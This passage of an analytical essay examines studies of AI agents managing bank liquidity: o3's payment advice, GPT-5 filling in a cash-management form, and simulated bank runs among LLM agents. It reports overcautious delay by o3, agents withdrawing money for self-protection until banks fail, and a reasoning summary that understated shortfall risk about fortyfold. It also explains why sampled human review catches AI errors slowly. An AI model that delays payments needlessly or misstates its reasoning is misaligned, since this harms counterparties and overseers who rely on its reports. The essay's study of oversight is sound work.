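Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, tested seven leading language models, but not o3, in other financial settings. In these simulations, each agent's choice affects the finances of the others. In one, fifteen depositors decide over twelve rounds whether to leave their money in a bank. The bank pays withdrawals from its cash and then by selling assets at a discount, so each withdrawal weakens it. In another, eight lenders decide whether to renew their loans to a borrower whose assets pay out later. The same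 model plays every role in an episode.

The bank and the borrower would both have survived if no agent had withdrawn, but 77 per cent of the bank-run episodes and 83 per cent of the lending episodes ended in failure. The bank failed in all five attempts with each of four models, out of seven tested, and survived all five with DeepSeek's model. Without any prompt to cause trouble, the agents withdrew to protect themselves, much as o3 held back payments to protect its bank.

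Fu and colleagues then let the depositors form coalitions whose members could not withdraw without notice. The failure rate in the bank runs fell from 77 to 26 per cent. Paying depositors to commit themselves worked less well, partly because the promised payments added to the bank's debts.

These failure rates do not apply to interbank payments. Fu and colleagues chose conditions in which both success and failure were possible. A run also destroys value, since the bank has to sell assets cheaply, while a payment that waits an hour usually settles the same day. And a bank with collateral can borrow from the central bank when its receipts are late, which the simulated bank could not do. Their third setting, a crowdfunding campaign, is more like interbank payments in that waiting does not use up anyone else's money, and 23 per cent of its episodes failed.

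The agents also could not talk to one another in the basic version of the experiment, whereas the banks in Canada could. Payments Canada held daily drop-in sessions for them during the first two weeks of Lynx and showed them how much money was sitting idle in the system. The banks discussed what they might gain by lowering their balances together before they did so on 16 September.

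## What the authors conclude about delegation and human oversight

Aldasoro and Desai want banks that automate cash management to keep "a human in the loop", a person who approves or can override what the AI proposes. That person's workload depends on how far the bank lets the AI act on its own.

### Five levels of autonomy

Aldasoro and Desai distinguish five levels and give a payment example for each. Their scheme follows a similar one in a 2025 book by Bornet and colleagues.

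| Level | What the AI does | What the cash manager does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Tool | Sends simple alerts and answers balance queries | Makes every decision |
| 2. Assistant | Recommends actions, such as a transfer of liquidity | Carries them out |
| 3. Operator | Follows set procedures, such as routing non-urgent payments under defined rules | Does not have to start each one |
| 4. Actor | Adjusts payment priorities or liquidity strategy as conditions change | Sets the risk limits |
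| 5. Agent | Runs the day's payments and liquidity from start to finish | Exercises minimal oversight |

The three scenarios test only the second level. Aldasoro and Desai call o3 an "AI agent" throughout, although this scheme uses that term only for systems at the fifth level.

The levels describe what a bank permits as much as what a model can do. The matching algorithm in CHAPS already works at the third level without a language model, since it settles queued payments under fixed rules without anyone having to start it. A bank could also move o3 from the second level to the fourth without improving the model, by connecting its answers to the payment system and setting a few limits. If o3 then chose to send $1 and hold $2 back, the $1 would be gone before anyone looked at the decision, whereas at the second level a cash manager can ignore that advice.

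### A multiple-choice form

Aldasoro and Desai place one test at the third level. In this test, GPT-5 filled in an online form through ChatGPT's agent mode, which lets the model operate a web browser. The first questions set a limit on the bank's liquidity and asked which payments to process. Later ones added uncertain receipts and possible urgent payments. The last group described unusual instructions, such as several $50 million transfers from a client who usually sends between $1 million and $5 million, and asked whether to process, defer, verify or flag them.

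The model opened the form and answered all the questions in one go, taking longer over the complex ones. When a question pointed to fraud or an operational problem, it tended to ask for human review. Aldasoro and Desai take this as a sign that it can "reliably manage routine cash management tasks while recognizing the limits of automation".

"Reliably" is too strong. Aldasoro and Desai give no score and report no repeated runs, only that the answers were generally fast and logically consistent. The $50 million case is also easy, because each transfer is at least ten times the client's usual size and a bank could catch it with a one-line rule. The four options included deferring to a person, and three of them avoid processing the payment, so a respondent choosing at random would appear cautious three times out of four.

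A harder test would include a legitimate $7 million transfer from the same client and count how often the model wrongly flagged it. Caution has no downside in a written exercise, but in a bank each false alarm takes up someone's time and delays a payment.

The model operated the browser by itself, but it only filled in a form and did not release payments. Its answers were recommendations and changed no bank's balance, so in cash management this test also stayed at the second level.

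### More cautious wording in 2026

Aldasoro and Desai toned down more than the main finding in the abstract of the journal version, published on 29 July 2026.

| | Working paper, November 2025 | Journal, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Whether an AI agent "can perform" liquidity management | Whether AI models "can assist with" it |
| Main finding | The agent "closely replicates" prudential practices | Its recommendations are "broadly consistent with" key practices |
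| Speed against liquidity | Tests the ability to "optimize" the trade-off | Tests the ability to "reason through" it |
| Implication | Routine tasks "could be automated" with general-purpose models | General-purpose models "may assist" routine decisions |

Aldasoro and Desai also stopped calling the recommendations "calibrated". The word did not fit the first scenario, in which o3 gave the same advice even as the chance of an urgent payment fell from 50 to 0.5 per cent. The new abstract still mentions automation, but by specialised systems that might one day handle "bounded tasks". The key points published with it add that realistic use may require purpose-built tuning, rigorous benchmarks and clear governance controls. These changes bring the claims closer to the experiments, which tested advice.

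Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) had already made a stronger version of the claim in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published in April. They write that AI agents can "independently manage liquidity" and prioritise payments in RTGS systems. They credit this to a BIS report to the G20 and do not list the working paper in their references. But they say the agents maintained precautionary buffers, put urgent payments first and weighed liquidity costs against delay, all without specialised training, which closely matches the working paper's three scenarios.

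If those scenarios are the evidence, it doesn't support "independently", since o3 only gave advice and managed no money.

### The risks and the proposed safeguards

The experiments did not test how an AI cash manager might fail in a crisis or under attack. Aldasoro and Desai rely mainly on earlier research and official reports to discuss these risks. A model that relies on past data may perform badly in unprecedented events, such as an extreme liquidity crisis or an unexpected change in regulation. It may also miss what an experienced person would grasp about a sudden geopolitical shock. Its workings are opaque, which makes errors hard to trace and correct, and poor data or a cyberattack could disrupt it.

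Other risks grow with adoption. If many banks use similar systems, the systems may all react the same way at once and make a crisis worse. Staff who rely on AI may lose the skill to do the work themselves. Banks may also come to depend on a few suppliers. The study's use of o3 is a small example of this dependence, because the model had disappeared from the ChatGPT website by the time the paper came out. A bank that had tested and approved o3 there would have had to test its replacement.

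In the paper, Aldasoro and Desai call for rigorous testing and human oversight, particularly of high-stakes decisions. In their SUERF brief, which is more specific, they advise banks to begin with low-risk work such as queues of non-urgent payments, keep audit logs of what the AI does, and have fallback procedures for when it fails. They also want banks and operators to simulate many agents together before any system-wide use, because one bank's delays affect the others.

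Starting with non-urgent payments limits the damage from any single mistake, but the gain is also smaller because fixed rules already handle these payments well. A language model is more useful when something unusual happens and no rule fits, but Aldasoro and Desai want people to keep making many of those decisions.

A payment that is low-risk for the sender may still matter to the receiving bank, which may be counting on the money to fund its own payments.

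### Saving on oversight while keeping people in charge

Aldasoro and Desai expect some of the savings to come from "reducing oversight costs", which is in tension with their call to keep a human in the loop. The two are compatible if people stop checking routine decisions and concentrate on the few that matter, but it is hard to know which ones those are.

Suppose a hypothetical bank sends 5,000 payments a day. If a person spent one minute approving each recommendation, the work would take 83 hours, a full day's work for more than ten people. If the AI instead released 99 per cent of the payments itself and referred the rest to a person, who spent five minutes on each, the work would take about four hours. Almost all of the time saved comes from the 4,950 payments that nobody checks. The saving over current practice would be smaller because fixed rules already release many routine payments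 without a person's approval.

The bank then depends on the AI to refer the right 50 payments. It might well refer one that looks like fraud, as the model did on the form, but there's no obvious reason to expect it to refer its own mistakes. When o3 recommended sending $1 and holding back $2, it didn't mark the advice as doubtful.

Random checks would help, but slowly. Suppose the AI handles five of the 4,950 unchecked payments wrongly each day, and a person reviews 50 of them at random. Even if the reviewer recognises every mistake, the chance of finding at least one on a given day is only about 5 per cent, so it would take about 20 working days on average to find the first. This is a good reason to keep the audit logs that Aldasoro and Desai recommend, because once the reviewer has found one mistake, the bank can search the logs for similar ones.

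Reading the model's explanations is also a weak check, because in the third scenario the summary of its reasoning understated the risk of a shortfall by a factor of about 40. A reviewer who redoes the calculations would catch such an error but save little time. Reviewers who see only exceptions may also get worse at the job, since they would get little practice with routine operations before having to take over in an unusual situation.

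Davidovic and Tourpe, citing Bank of England discussions, point out that delaying a payment for human approval could increase liquidity risk. They still want a person to approve high-value or high-risk transactions, but they don't consider this sufficient when decisions must be made very quickly or many things fail at once.

Human approval therefore suits the choice of initial liquidity better than the release of payments. A bank normally chooses its initial liquidity once, before the day starts, so a person has time to check a single number and recalculate the risk. Because the bank releases payments all day, limits fixed in advance are more practical for that decision.

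A bank may also have too little reason to pay for oversight, because it bears only part of the costs when agents' timing choices strain liquidity. In Davidovic and Tourpe's classification of risks, those costs fall on the payment system, the central bank and the participants generally.

### Separating judgement from execution

Davidovic and Tourpe propose relying less on a person's attention by separating payments into three layers. In the first, AI agents interpret goals and plan what to do. In the second, fixed rules determine whether a proposed payment is within the agent's authority and complies with regulation. In the third, the settlement system executes the approved instructions without changing them. The second layer prevents an agent's unpredictable judgement from directly causing an irreversible transfer.

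The kind of judgement o3 made belongs in the first layer, and an RTGS system such as Lynx belongs in the third. Davidovic and Tourpe list liquidity management under the third layer. That placement fits the offsetting algorithms in CHAPS and Lynx better than it fits a bank's choice of how much money to set aside.

A bank would have to write its own rules for the second layer. It might require a person's approval for any payment above $20 million and forbid the agent to let the balance fall below $50 million. These rules would stop a reckless payment but wouldn't prevent unnecessary delay, because an agent that holds back a payment submits nothing to check and keeps the balance high. Excessive delay is the more likely fault in a model that held back two $1 payments because there was a 0.5 per cent chance of an urgent one. The bank would therefore also need limits on delay, such as a maximum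 time in the queue or sending targets like those in Lynx.

Davidovic and Tourpe favour graduated responses to a faulty agent over an abrupt shutdown, which could itself cause disruption. If a bank stopped its agent at noon and had nobody ready to take over, its outgoing payments would stop too, and other banks would wait for the money.

### When many banks use similar agents

*Agentic Payments* (2026), an article in the September monthly report of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, also says that institutions could use agents to plan, bundle and submit payments and to manage liquidity. Andersen (2026), in *Tysk centralbank*, a Swedish news report on the article, says agents could also choose the settlement system. The Bundesbank says that agentic payments still have a small market share and that most of the technology is at an early stage. It expects users to limit an agent's freedom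 in advance, for example by capping amounts, much as a customer authorises a direct debit.

The Bundesbank also warns of herding, in which similar agents act the same way at once and increase the risk to the whole system. PYMNTS's *What Happens When 10,000 Treasury Agents Make the Same Decision?* (2026), a trade-press article about the warning, applies it to the agents that companies might use to manage their cash. These agents could cause gridlock if they all delayed payments to preserve cash, or a sudden demand for liquidity if they all sped payments up in response to the same signal.

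o3's steady advice to hold payments back in the first scenario makes this worry more concrete. Aldasoro and Desai count this stability in the model's favour, and for a single bank it is useful. But if every bank in a system faced that situation and used o3, they would all hold their payments back at once.

But similar models don't always behave alike. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee found that AI agents in investment experiments relied mainly on their private information and less on market trends. In an ECB experiment, identical models with identical instructions sometimes formed different beliefs about what the others would do. Neither experiment involved payments between banks, so the multi-agent simulations that Aldasoro and Desai recommend would be needed to find out whether herding is likely there.

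### Whether the EU AI Act applies

Aldasoro and Desai cite the European Union's AI Act as an example of regulation that demands "meaningful human oversight". They say it places strict requirements on high-risk systems, "especially those affecting critical financial decisions". A reader could easily infer that these requirements cover an AI cash manager at a bank.

An AI agent that decides how much liquidity a bank holds or when it releases a payment probably doesn't count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act as adopted in 2024. The financial uses that the Act lists as high-risk concern individuals: assessing a person's creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. The Act also lists safety components in critical infrastructure, but it names only digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity, and leaves out banking and payment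 systems.

In *Selected European law challenges related to the use of artificial intelligence payment agents*, Grabowski and Costea (2026) argue that the EU would reduce the risks of AI payment agents by expressly recognising their payments as a high-risk use. This proposal makes sense only if the AI Act doesn't already do so.

The Act originally set August 2026 as the start of most requirements for the listed uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. The change makes little difference to a bank's cash manager, because these requirements would not apply to a use outside the list on either date.

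The EU AI Act's requirement for human oversight applies to high-risk systems, so it would probably not oblige a bank to keep a person in charge of an AI cash manager. Other European rules may matter more. Grabowski and Costea note that, depending on its design, an arrangement for payment agents may fall under the rules on outsourcing by banks and under DORA, the EU's regulation on how financial firms withstand IT failures. Those rules are relevant to Aldasoro and Desai's worry about dependence on a few suppliers.
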